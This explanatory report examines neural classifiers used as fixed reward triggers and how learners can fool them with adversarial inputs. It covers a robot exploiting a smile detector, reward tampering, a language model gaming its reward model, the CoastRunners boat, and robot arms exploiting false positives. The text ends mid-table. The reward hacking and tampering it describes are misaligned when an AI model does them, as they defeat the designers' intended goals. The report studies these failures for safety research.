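# Can a learner fool its own innate rewards? Adversarial inputs to neural classifiers that trigger reward

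## What is an innate reward trigger, and why would one be a neural classifier?

Reinforcement learning is learning in which behaviour that leads to reward becomes more frequent. The term covers both a method for training artificial systems and an account of how animals learn. In either case, something has to determine when reward is due. In animals, circuits present from birth do part of this. Food is rewarding to a hungry rat, and injury is punishing, before the rat has learned anything about either. Such a circuit is one kind of innate reward trigger, which is a detector that is fixed before learning starts and whose output the learner receives as reward.

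Some researchers would like to give artificial systems reward triggers for seeing a happy face, winning someone's approval or being safe. They hope that a machine rewarded roughly as people are would come to care about roughly the same things people do. No simple sensor can detect these situations, so the obvious substitute is a neural network trained to recognise them. Such networks make mistakes that a capable learner might find and exploit.

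### A robot paid for smiles

Suppose a household robot has a camera and a smile detector. Its designers train the detector on photographs that people have labelled "smiling" or "not smiling", freeze it, and connect its output to the robot's reward. The robot starts to learn only after this. The *intended situation*, the state of the world that the designers mean to reward, is that a person in the room is actually pleased.

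The detector is a *classifier*, a trained function that maps an input (here a camera image) to a score for membership in a category. The raw score, or *logit*, can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula turns a logit z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50% and a logit of 2.2 to about 90%. The designers pick a *threshold* above which an image counts as a smile. If they set it at 2.2, the robot gets one point for every frame that scores higher and nothing for the rest. They could instead use the score itself as the reward. The robot would then get more reward for a broad grin than for a faint smile, and even more for any image that scored higher still, regardless of what it showed.

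The *reward function* is the whole rule that turns situations into reward, in this case the classifier, the threshold and the one point. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, which training adjusts to gain more reward. Since reward often comes some time after the action that earned it, the usual target of training is a discounted sum of future rewards, which McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, write out in the standard way:

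R_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a smile three steps away counts for about 0.73 of a point now. The robot cannot observe the sum of discounted future rewards in advance, so it learns an estimate called the *value function*. After a few weeks, the value function might assign a very high value to carrying coffee towards the bedroom, although coffee has never produced any reward by itself. The value function keeps changing with experience, unlike the trigger, which is fixed from the start.

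A *false positive* is an input that sets off the trigger when the intended situation is absent, such as a toothpaste advertisement on television or a polite smile from a bored guest. An *adversarial input*, which need not look like a face, is one that a person or process has found by searching for inputs that make a classifier give a wrong output.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Much of the current interest in innate triggers comes from a theory of the brain that Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, sets out in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), part of a series on making future brain-like AI safe. He divides the brain by whether each region learns from scratch. The regions that do form the *learning subsystem*, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. On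 his account, its outputs are random early in life and become useful through experience.

The *steering subsystem* is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares its contents to the "business logic" in company software, the code that specifies what to do under particular conditions. For example, it produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and it sends out a certain set of signals when the senses match a rough template for energy-dense food. Some of the signals go to the learning subsystem as reward. A human cortex and a squirrel cortex may run similar learning algorithms, but humans learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things. Adam Marblestone, in an essay on the theory for the magazine Asterisk, adds that a reward for survival or reproduction would come far too late to shape a young animal, so evolution supplied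 intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and social bonding.

The theory's account of vision carries over most directly to software. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that the genome could not have built this reaction on top of the visual cortex. The cortex learns from scratch, so although some of its neurons may come to respond to expanding dark blobs, the genome cannot specify in advance which ones, and cannot wire them to the circuit for running away. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own visual processing, which Byrnes locates in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that, according to Marblestone, also detects faces. Learned concepts such as debt or professional respect must also be connected to the innate circuits, and Byrnes proposes that learned predictors called thought assessors do this.

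All of this is a hypothesis. Marblestone is sympathetic to it but calls it "far from validated in its details". In support, he cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. We would expect this if evolution had built many specialised circuits into those regions, but a count of cell types is weak evidence about what the cells compute. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists likely opponents of the hypothesis, including most evolutionary psychologists, who hold that the cortex comes with innate modules.

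An engineer can build a machine on this plan whichever side is right about brains, and the argument about the mouse then applies to the machine. If the machine's perception starts from random settings, nobody can know in advance which part of the network will represent "my owner is pleased", so the designers have to supply a separate recogniser and train it beforehand. Byrnes says he would put two sensory-processing systems into an artificial general intelligence for this reason.

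He does not claim to know what the reward function of such a machine should contain, and the smile detector is not his design. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, he calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, as a smile detector's do. He thinks human social drives work differently, through circuits that detect some of the learner's own thoughts.

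### Why a receptor is not enough

Some innate rewards need no recogniser. Sugar binds to receptors on the tongue, and tissue damage excites nerve endings that respond to little else. Similarly, a robot's reward can come directly from its battery reading, an example in Gureckis Lab's introduction to reinforcement learning. Artificial sweeteners can also activate the sugar receptors, but these receptors respond to a narrow physical property that usually accompanies nutrition.

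A smile has no such property. A camera records it as a grid of brightness values, which change completely when the face turns or someone switches off the lamp. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 of these values, and nobody knows how to write down a rule that identifies smiles from them. But people can easily label examples, and a neural network can fit a function to the labels. A program that only reads and writes text doesn't even have a tongue or skin to which its designers could attach a reward.

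Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates a drawback of relying on inference by comparing a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same rule, even though the first sounds much better, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects. Similarly, a reward for pleasing people is in practice a reward for inputs that the classifier scores as pleased people, and nobody will notice the difference as long as the two coincide.

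An image classifier is the natural tool for detecting happy faces, and engineers have already connected facial expressions to reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes work by Broekens in which a robot learned significantly faster when people's expressions supplemented its ordinary reward. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used expressions less directly, training a network to predict, from a car's camera view alone, how likely the driver was to be smiling. To train it, they filmed five people who each drove around a simulated maze for about 11 minutes, and measured their smiles with software whose output had correlated at 0.85 with human coding on similar videos.

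A simulated car that favoured directions with a high predicted smile drove for 80 seconds on average before it hit something, compared with 53 seconds for the same car without the smile term, so the signal was useful. The experiment only weakly tests whether the signal was robust, because the car chose among only five steering angles and its policy was not trained further against the smile network.

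For approval, at least in text, the tool is a *preference model*. This is a kind of *reward model*, a network that is trained on human judgements and whose score serves as reward. People compare two answers to the same question, and training raises the score of the answer they prefer relative to the other. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))), where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores. Only the difference between scores has meaning, so there is no threshold above which an answer counts as approved. A preference model is an innate trigger if its designers freeze it before the learner starts, but not if they keep updating it with new judgements.

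For safety the tool is a danger detector, and McDuff and Kapoor built one. When a person is startled or anxious, blood moves away from the extremities and the pulse wave at the fingertip narrows. They recorded this signal from four people who drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes each, and trained an eight-layer network to predict it from the image in front of the driver. On held-out recordings the typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network predicted stress as the car came near a wall, before any contact. McDuff and Kapoor then blended the prediction with an ordinary driving reward,

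total reward = λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (predicted calm),

and with a suitable λ the car learned faster than with either ingredient alone. The network stands in for people's reactions to danger, which is a different thing from danger. A room full of carbon monoxide would not alarm it.

### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave the first clear statement of the plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in *Computer Graphics*. He wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that laws are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. But any learner needs some values to reinforce its behaviour, so people could choose values that make the machine want them to be happy.

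To do this, he proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative when they are not. The simple machine is a classifier, and hard-wiring turns it into an innate reward trigger. Hibbard also wanted the complex machine to learn to predict future happiness and to treat the predictions as values, which comes close to what is now called a value function.

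In the column, Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn behaviour that causes the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model the love of a mother, who values each child separately. He did not discuss a recogniser that misfires. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised that objection in *Magical Categories* and earlier work, where he asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

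By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2006 mailing-list reply, he pointed to his 2004 paper, in which the recognisers keep learning and are reinforced by the agreement of the people they currently recognise. The trigger is then no longer fixed, and the machine has a reason to influence the people whose agreement trains it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) builds on this idea with a form of care that the network learns and that its own reward cannot alter afterwards.

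### Fooling the trigger, rewriting it, and rewarding the wrong thing

Suppose the household robot holds a photograph of a grinning face in front of its camera, or arranges the laundry into a pattern that the network happens to score as a smile. The robot gets the reward even though nobody in the room is pleased, and the code runs as its designers wrote it. This report is about learners that use such inputs to fool the trigger.

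A robot with access to its own software could instead lower the threshold until every frame triggers the reward, or write a large number straight into the memory that holds the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward function tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It requires no misclassification. The classifier still gives the image of an empty room a low score, but the robot gets the reward anyway.

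Now suppose the robot bakes a cake every afternoon for an owner with diabetes. The detector correctly detects that the owner is pleased, but the designers mistakenly chose to reward momentary pleasure. Hibbard's machine for average happiness would fail in the same way, however well it recognised happiness.

Papers classify these cases differently. Everitt and colleagues class the photograph as tampering with the reward function's *input*, because it breaks the normal relation between the room and the camera image. The laundry would probably not count, since the camera shows it accurately and the network misclassifies it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly puts adversarial inputs to a reward model under "reward gaming", together with badly specified rewards, and interference with the observation under "reward tampering". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses "reward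 gaming" for both, including a simulated gardener that can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, separates exploits of the evaluator from exploits of the environment, and lists camera-angle tricks with the latter. The photograph and the laundry belong together here because in both cases an intact trigger fires when the intended situation is absent.

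The remedies differ too. Secure software and hardware would stop the robot from editing its threshold but would not solve the laundry problem. No gain in classifier accuracy would help the owner with diabetes, but a more accurate classifier might help with the laundry. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that better reward models could solve problems like the laundry one in principle, but that whether they can in practice is one of the biggest open questions.

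How freely a learner can fool its trigger depends on its situation. A robot cannot set individual pixels in its camera image, so it has to arrange real objects and light to produce the image it needs. If it tapes a photograph over its only camera, it also blinds itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears once the detector has its own camera. A language model faces a much smaller obstacle because it writes the text that its reward model scores.

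## Why can the wrong input fire a classifier, and would higher accuracy prevent it?

Engineers usually check a classifier on images kept out of its training. If a smile detector labels 990 out of 1,000 such photographs correctly, its accuracy is 99%. This figure is an average over the kind of photographs the engineers collected. A robot rewarded through the detector will see other things, including scenes it has arranged itself, and some may fire the detector even though nobody is smiling. Since 2013, researchers studying image classifiers have explained how a network can do very well on average and still fail on an image that somebody has searched for.

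### A small change to a photograph

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong label. Write x for the image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, r for the change, f for the classifier and l for the wrong label. The task is then to

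minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of the altered image still between 0 and 1. Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search. It relies on the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the label l a low probability. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the *gradient* of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as each pixel became slightly brighter. The search changes the pixels step by step to lower the loss, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original photograph. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but adjusts the weights instead of the images.

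The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich, although the typical pixel had changed by less than 1% of the brightness range.

Random changes reduce accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

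Images altered to fool one network can also fool others, which suggests that they don't just exploit an accident of a single network's training. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one small network and showed them to another with fewer units, the second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. Many of the altered digits even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

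### How 10,000 small shifts add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that requires only arithmetic. It is easiest to follow for a *linear* classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get the score.

Suppose a linear smile detector reads an image of 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of an empty sofa scores −3, which corresponds to a smile probability of about 5%. Now shift every pixel by 0.05, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where the weight is negative. Each shift raises the score by only 0.0005, but all of them push the same way:

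10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

The score rises from −3 to +2, and the probability from about 5% to 88%. The household robot's threshold was 2.2, so shifts of just over 0.052 would earn it a point for an empty sofa.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical total is then 0.0005 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.05, and the probability stays between about 4.5% and 5%. Matching the deliberate pattern by chance would take a deviation 100 times the typical size. In general, with n pixels, an average weight size m and a shift of ε per pixel, the deliberate pattern adds ε·m·n to the score, while a random one typically changes it by about ε·m·√n. The advantage of searching is therefore a factor of about √n, which grows with the camera's resolution and would be 1,000 at a million pixels.

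A learner can find the pattern without access to the weights. If the score itself is the reward, a learner that could set pixels one at a time would brighten a pixel, keep the change if the reward went up, and darken the pixel otherwise. After 10,000 tests it would have the whole pattern, whereas blind guessing would have to pick it out of 2^10,000 possibilities. A threshold makes this harder. A robot that gets one point above 2.2 and nothing below it gets the same reward for a score of −3 as for +1, so the reward can't show it which changes help until some input has already fired the detector.

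Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label:

change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image).

With ε at 0.25, the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

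When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image gradually along the attack direction, the classifier gave wrong answers over one long unbroken stretch. Szegedy and colleagues had imagined adversarial inputs as rare pockets that random sampling would seldom hit. Goodfellow's group argues that the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point it reaches, which would also help explain why one altered image fools several networks.

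The linear account does not fully hold for neural networks. Networks of the common type compute a function made up of many flat pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many pieces an image crosses as it changes. It found that a photograph and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the network were linear around the photograph. It also found significantly more bends in the attack direction than in a random direction. The addition of many small effects is still a good explanation of why searching for a change works better than adding random noise, but the 10,000-pixel calculation is exact only for the linear detector.

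### Images that show nothing at all

So far the altered photograph had to look like the original, because the aim was to find mistakes that no person would make. A robot seeking reward can also use inputs that look nothing like the original.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped it too. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and, for each category, keeps the image with the highest score so far. Unlike the gradient methods, this search uses only the classifier's output, which is roughly what a learner sees when that output is its reward.

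For handwritten digits, each run of evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that a network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. It was harder to fool a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. When evolution could change each pixel separately, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories reached 99%.

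A second search built images out of regular patterns, with symmetries and repetitions, and could not set individual pixels. After 5,000 generations its images reached a median confidence of 88.11%, about as high as the network's confidence on natural photographs. It did much better than the search with more control over single pixels, because its patterns produced visible features that the network had learned to use. A robot cannot set individual pixels either, and this result suggests that the limit may not stop it from fooling its classifier. However, the images in this experiment went straight into the network as files, without passing through a lens.

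Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that evolution would produce recognisable pictures, and a few did resemble their category. More often the image contained only the parts that distinguish a category from the others. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had raised it. By analogy, a smile detector might give a wall of disconnected mouths a higher score than a face.

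In their explanation, an ordinary classifier learns to separate categories, so it divides the space of possible images among them, including the enormous regions that contain no photographs. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "baseball" region and still be far from every baseball the network has processed. A *generative* model, which also estimates how likely an image is to occur, might flag such an image as suspicious. At the time, generative models didn't work well enough on large photographs for the researchers to test this.

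Sometimes plain noise is enough to get a false positive. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of pure static to a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, and it gave one of the categories a probability above 50% for 93.4% of the images. About half of these false positives were classified as frogs and none as trucks or aeroplanes, so noise would have been useless to a learner rewarded for trucks. However, changing the static by a single gradient step made the network classify every sample they tried as a truck, and 24.7% of samples as an aeroplane, the hardest category. Because a reward trigger responds to only one category, it matters a great deal whether the learner relies on noise or searches for an input that works.

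Some classifiers don't fail like this. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. On the digit task, it gave no false positives when shown static. But such units also respond poorly when a familiar object moves or turns, and every deeper version that resisted attack had high error even on its training images. A smile detector like this might reject the wall of mouths but also miss most of the household's smiles.

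### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training for accuracy is itself a cause of these errors. If so, the errors aren't just imperfections left over from training, which more data and higher accuracy ought to remove.

They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image x into a number. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average, meaning the expected value of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if this remains true after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. The shape of a dog's ears is probably a robust feature. A faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of dogs may be useful without being robust. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust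 useful features, because both reduce the number of errors.

To test whether the fragile features carry real information, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen category, then labelled it as that category. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photographs, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to a person. On normal, correctly labelled photographs, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network with ordinary training. In a harsher version, they chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible shapes consistently indicated the wrong category. A network trained this way still scored 43.7%.

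The only link between images and labels that could help the new network classify normal photographs was a pattern too faint for people to notice. Such patterns must therefore be real regularities in photographs, and a smile detector trained to be as accurate as possible will presumably use any similar regularities in pictures of smiles. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. So even a perfect test score would not show that a detector is robust.

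Others have challenged the argument. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, because truly useful ones should also allow a network to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial inputs involve no such features and only exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility. The distinction has some practical importance, since better training might remove a bug without reducing accuracy, whereas a detector that gives up a useful feature becomes less accurate. Designers of a trigger mainly need to know that fragile features exist, and the experiment with the wrong labels is good evidence that they do.

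### Image robustness in 2026

Since then researchers have built hundreds of classifiers to withstand small changes, mostly by adversarial training, which means training on inputs found by searching for the classifier's errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these hardened networks with ordinary ones, using results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that subjects every entry to the same four attacks. For each collection of images, the table gives the accuracy of the best ordinary network, then the accuracy of the most robust network with and without an attack.

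| Collection | Best ordinary network, no attack | Most robust network, no attack | Most robust network, under attack | Largest change allowed per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 8/255 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 4/255 |

None of the 186 hardened networks was as accurate on unaltered images as the best ordinary one, partly because the best ordinary networks use stronger designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or similar design, hardening still lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. The weakness also seems general. Judging by its title, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)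 concerns most networks of a type standard in image recognition.

These attacks may change a pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range, or half that on ImageNet. The leaderboard sets this limit so that the correct label stays the same. A learner looking for reward isn't bound by this limit, so even 100% accuracy under these attacks wouldn't show how the detector handles a wall of mouths.

### When the learner does the searching

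A learner that wants to fire its own trigger has an easier task than the researchers in these experiments, because any input that fires it will do. The learner doesn't have to start from a given photograph or stay close to it, and the result doesn't have to look natural to anyone else.

Reaching the target is harder. Szegedy and colleagues could set any pixel to any value and compute the gradient from the network's weights. The household robot can only move objects and lamps, each of which changes thousands of pixels at once, and it learns from the reward alone whether that helped. A pattern that works from one spot may stop working when the robot rolls forward 10 centimetres or the sun comes out. The robot also has to be able to reproduce the pattern. A language model is much closer to the researchers' position because it writes its reward model's input itself, and even gibberish can get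 high scores from top-ranked reward models.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was early in applying the worry about adversarial examples to reward. The post, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is best known for a boat in the video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along a race course but not for progress around it. The trained boat learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The game counted the targets correctly, so no classifier misfired. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, as with the robot that bakes cakes for a diabetic owner.

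But the authors also considered remedies, including inferring a reward function for a new game from those of many similar games. They warned that if this process used neural networks, adversarial examples could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. They did not test this experimentally, but the same reasoning applies directly to a smile detector. The images Nguyen and colleagues evolved lie in regions like these, except that the classifier's score was not used as a reward.

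A danger detector's output is a penalty, so the learner gains from the opposite error, a *false negative*, in which the detector misses a real danger. Szegedy and colleagues produced false negatives in a car detector by altering photographs of cars until the detector no longer recognised them. A robot with McDuff and Kapoor's calm-based reward could similarly gain from any view of a nearby wall that the network scored as relaxing.

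A false negative is in one respect harder to arrange than a false positive, because the danger has to be present and the robot must hide or disguise it. A robot that stares at a blank ceiling keeps its danger detector from firing, but it hasn't fooled the detector. The incentive to fool it is greatest when something valuable lies beyond the danger. For example, a robot that has learned which lighting keeps the detector from firing can take a shortcut past an open stairwell without incurring the penalty, though a fall would still damage it.

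### Yudkowsky and Hibbard

The dispute over Hibbard's hard-wired happiness recogniser and Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces predates all these experiments. In June 2006, Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build hard-wired recognition that would "exceed the recognition accuracy of current humans" and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also thought the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

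In his e-mail reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two images apart from classifying them as the designer would like. Any program can detect that a smiley face and a person differ by comparing pixels, but the images don't show how the designer wants them classified. Suppose the training set consists of smiles marked "plus", and dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". One rule that fits these examples counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and another excludes them, and nothing in the examples favours the second rule. In his view, more computing power would not help.

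*Magical Categories* calculates that a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and that the number of ways to divide these into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Any realistic training set is consistent with an enormous number of these divisions. Which one the network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about an army network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It learned to detect cloudy weather instead, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days.

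Taken alone, the counting argument would prove too much. It applies equally to a detector for cats, and networks recognise new photographs of cats perfectly well, so their inductive bias must often agree with ours. The experiments from 2013 onwards are better evidence because they show where it disagrees. In them, networks with excellent test scores use patterns that people cannot see, and give high scores to pictures of nothing. (Human vision is not a flawless standard either, since adversarial images can mislead people to some extent.)

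Hibbard was right that the smiley face is a poor example, because designers who have thought of it can add a few thousand smiley faces to the training set and mark them "minus". But those examples don't protect against inputs the designers haven't thought of, which a search can find.

His charge of contradiction fails for the hard-wired design, because the learner and the recogniser are separate networks and only the learner keeps improving. A very capable robot may understand that it is facing a painted wall and still receive the reward, because the frozen detector controls the reward. The charge is stronger against his 2004 design, in which recognition goes on learning. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then look for easily produced imitations of people expressing agreement.

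He also argued that a flawless concept of a smile would not be enough, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That is true, but the detector would then be working correctly, and the mistake would be the decision to reward smiles.

### What a one-in-a-million error rate buys

Someone defending Hibbard today could point out that deep networks recognise faces very reliably and generate convincing photographs of people who have never existed. The defender could argue that these networks must have learned a great deal about what a face is, and that the fear they would leave out something essential now looks exaggerated.

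A generated face is a sample of what the network has learned is typical, whereas a learner under reward looks for whatever scores highest. A detector used as a reward therefore has to be right about every input the search can reach. The experiments with digits suggest that good average performance guarantees little here. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative network, which had learned to model the digits themselves and not just the boundaries between them. It misclassified 0.88% of normal digits and 97.5% of altered ones. They left open whether some other kind of generative training would do better, and one small model from 2013 cannot settle the question for today's image generators.

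A detector's error rate is the probability that it is wrong about an image drawn from the test distribution, so it measures average performance. A safe trigger must work even in the worst case, which means that no image the learner can bring about fires the detector unless someone is smiling. An error rate above zero, however small, doesn't guarantee this, and even a rate of zero wouldn't if the learner can produce images outside the test distribution.

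Suppose, generously, that the smile detector wrongly fires on one smile-free image in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, its designers would need to test about three million smile-free images without a false positive. At 30 frames a second, the robot's camera delivers ten million frames in just under four days. If they are all smile-free and we treat them as independent, we should expect about ten false positives, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000.

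An ordinary user of the detector could ignore ten errors in ten million. But each error rewards the robot for something easy, and learning makes the robot more likely to do it again. Suppose one of the ten errors came from a striped towel hanging over a chair, and the robot learns to hang it there. If it then spends half its day looking at the towel, half of the frames it sees are false positives. The detector's error rate on the robot's input has risen from one in a million to one in two, even though the detector hasn't changed.

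Higher accuracy does help. At one error in a billion, the same robot would get its first false positive after a little over a year. A thousand robots that share what they learn would get their first one after about nine hours.

In some ways, these figures overestimate how quickly the robot would find a false positive it could use. Successive frames are nearly identical, so four days of video contain far fewer than ten million separate tries, and a false positive that depends on a passing reflection is useless if the robot can't reproduce the reflection. But the calculation also assumes that the robot finds errors by chance, which is the weakest kind of search. If the raw score is the reward, the robot can follow small increases in the score toward an error, and the waiting times above no longer apply.

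## Do robots learn to fool the classifiers that reward them?

Roboticists have been running versions of the smile-detector experiment for years, with robot arms as the learners and classifiers that judge whether a mug is on a coaster or a drawer is open. These outcomes are much easier to check than whether someone is pleased, so an experimenter can tell whether a robot has done the task or only raised its score. In some experiments, the robot only raised its score. In others, it got better at the task but also became more prone to a mistake that the classifier rewards.

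### Log-probability as reward

A robot arm has no sensor for a book being on a shelf. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the usual substitute. It is a classifier trained on images of successes and failures. After each action, it gives the new camera image a probability p of showing a success, and the robot receives

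reward = log p.

The reward is a log-probability, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when the network is certain of success. A probability of 0.5 gives about −0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward images more frequent, the robot acts again, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps. The reward often rises smoothly as the arm approaches its goal, which guides the robot before it has ever succeeded. It can guide the robot just as well towards an image that the network wrongly scores as a success.

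The classifier can make two kinds of error, and they affect learning differently. If the network fails to recognise a mug near the edge of the coaster, the robot gets little reward for putting the mug there and learns to put it in the middle instead, which does no harm. If the network accepts a mug lying next to the coaster (a false positive), the robot gets the full reward for putting it there, repeats the action, and may soon do nothing else. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute exploitation of the classifier to false positives. A test of overall accuracy counts both kinds of error, even though the robot seeks out only false positives.

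### A mug, a cloth and a bookshelf

Singh and colleagues trained a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The policy's only input was an 84-by-84-pixel colour image. They supplied 80 images of success for each task, and training took between 90 minutes and four hours. They compared a fixed classifier with three setups in which the classifier kept learning.

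One of these adapts a method called VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had introduced a year earlier. VICE uses the states the robot reaches as examples of failure and keeps retraining the classifier to separate them from the person's images of success. Write a for how common an image is among the person's examples and b for how common it is among the robot's own. Leaving aside a correction for the policy's choice of action, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both outputs

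a / (a + b).

A mug lying next to the coaster never appears in the person's examples, so a is zero, and the score should fall towards zero once the robot has produced that image often enough. VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures, but those resemble the person's examples. If such images are equally common in both sets, they still score one half, so success remains the better choice. However, VICE depends entirely on the person's examples. With too few, the network can rely on details specific to those images, and the original method sometimes needed several thousand examples.

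In the second arrangement, the robot shows a person, at fixed intervals, the recent image that the classifier scored highest, and the person says whether it is a success. The labeled image joins the training set, and the classifier trains further. Singh and colleagues found that a more common approach, asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain, didn't work very well. They only needed the classifier to avoid false positives, not to be accurate everywhere, and a false positive is by definition an image with a high score.

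The last arrangement combines VICE with these questions. The table gives the success rates over ten trials per task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions to a person | Both | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 25 |
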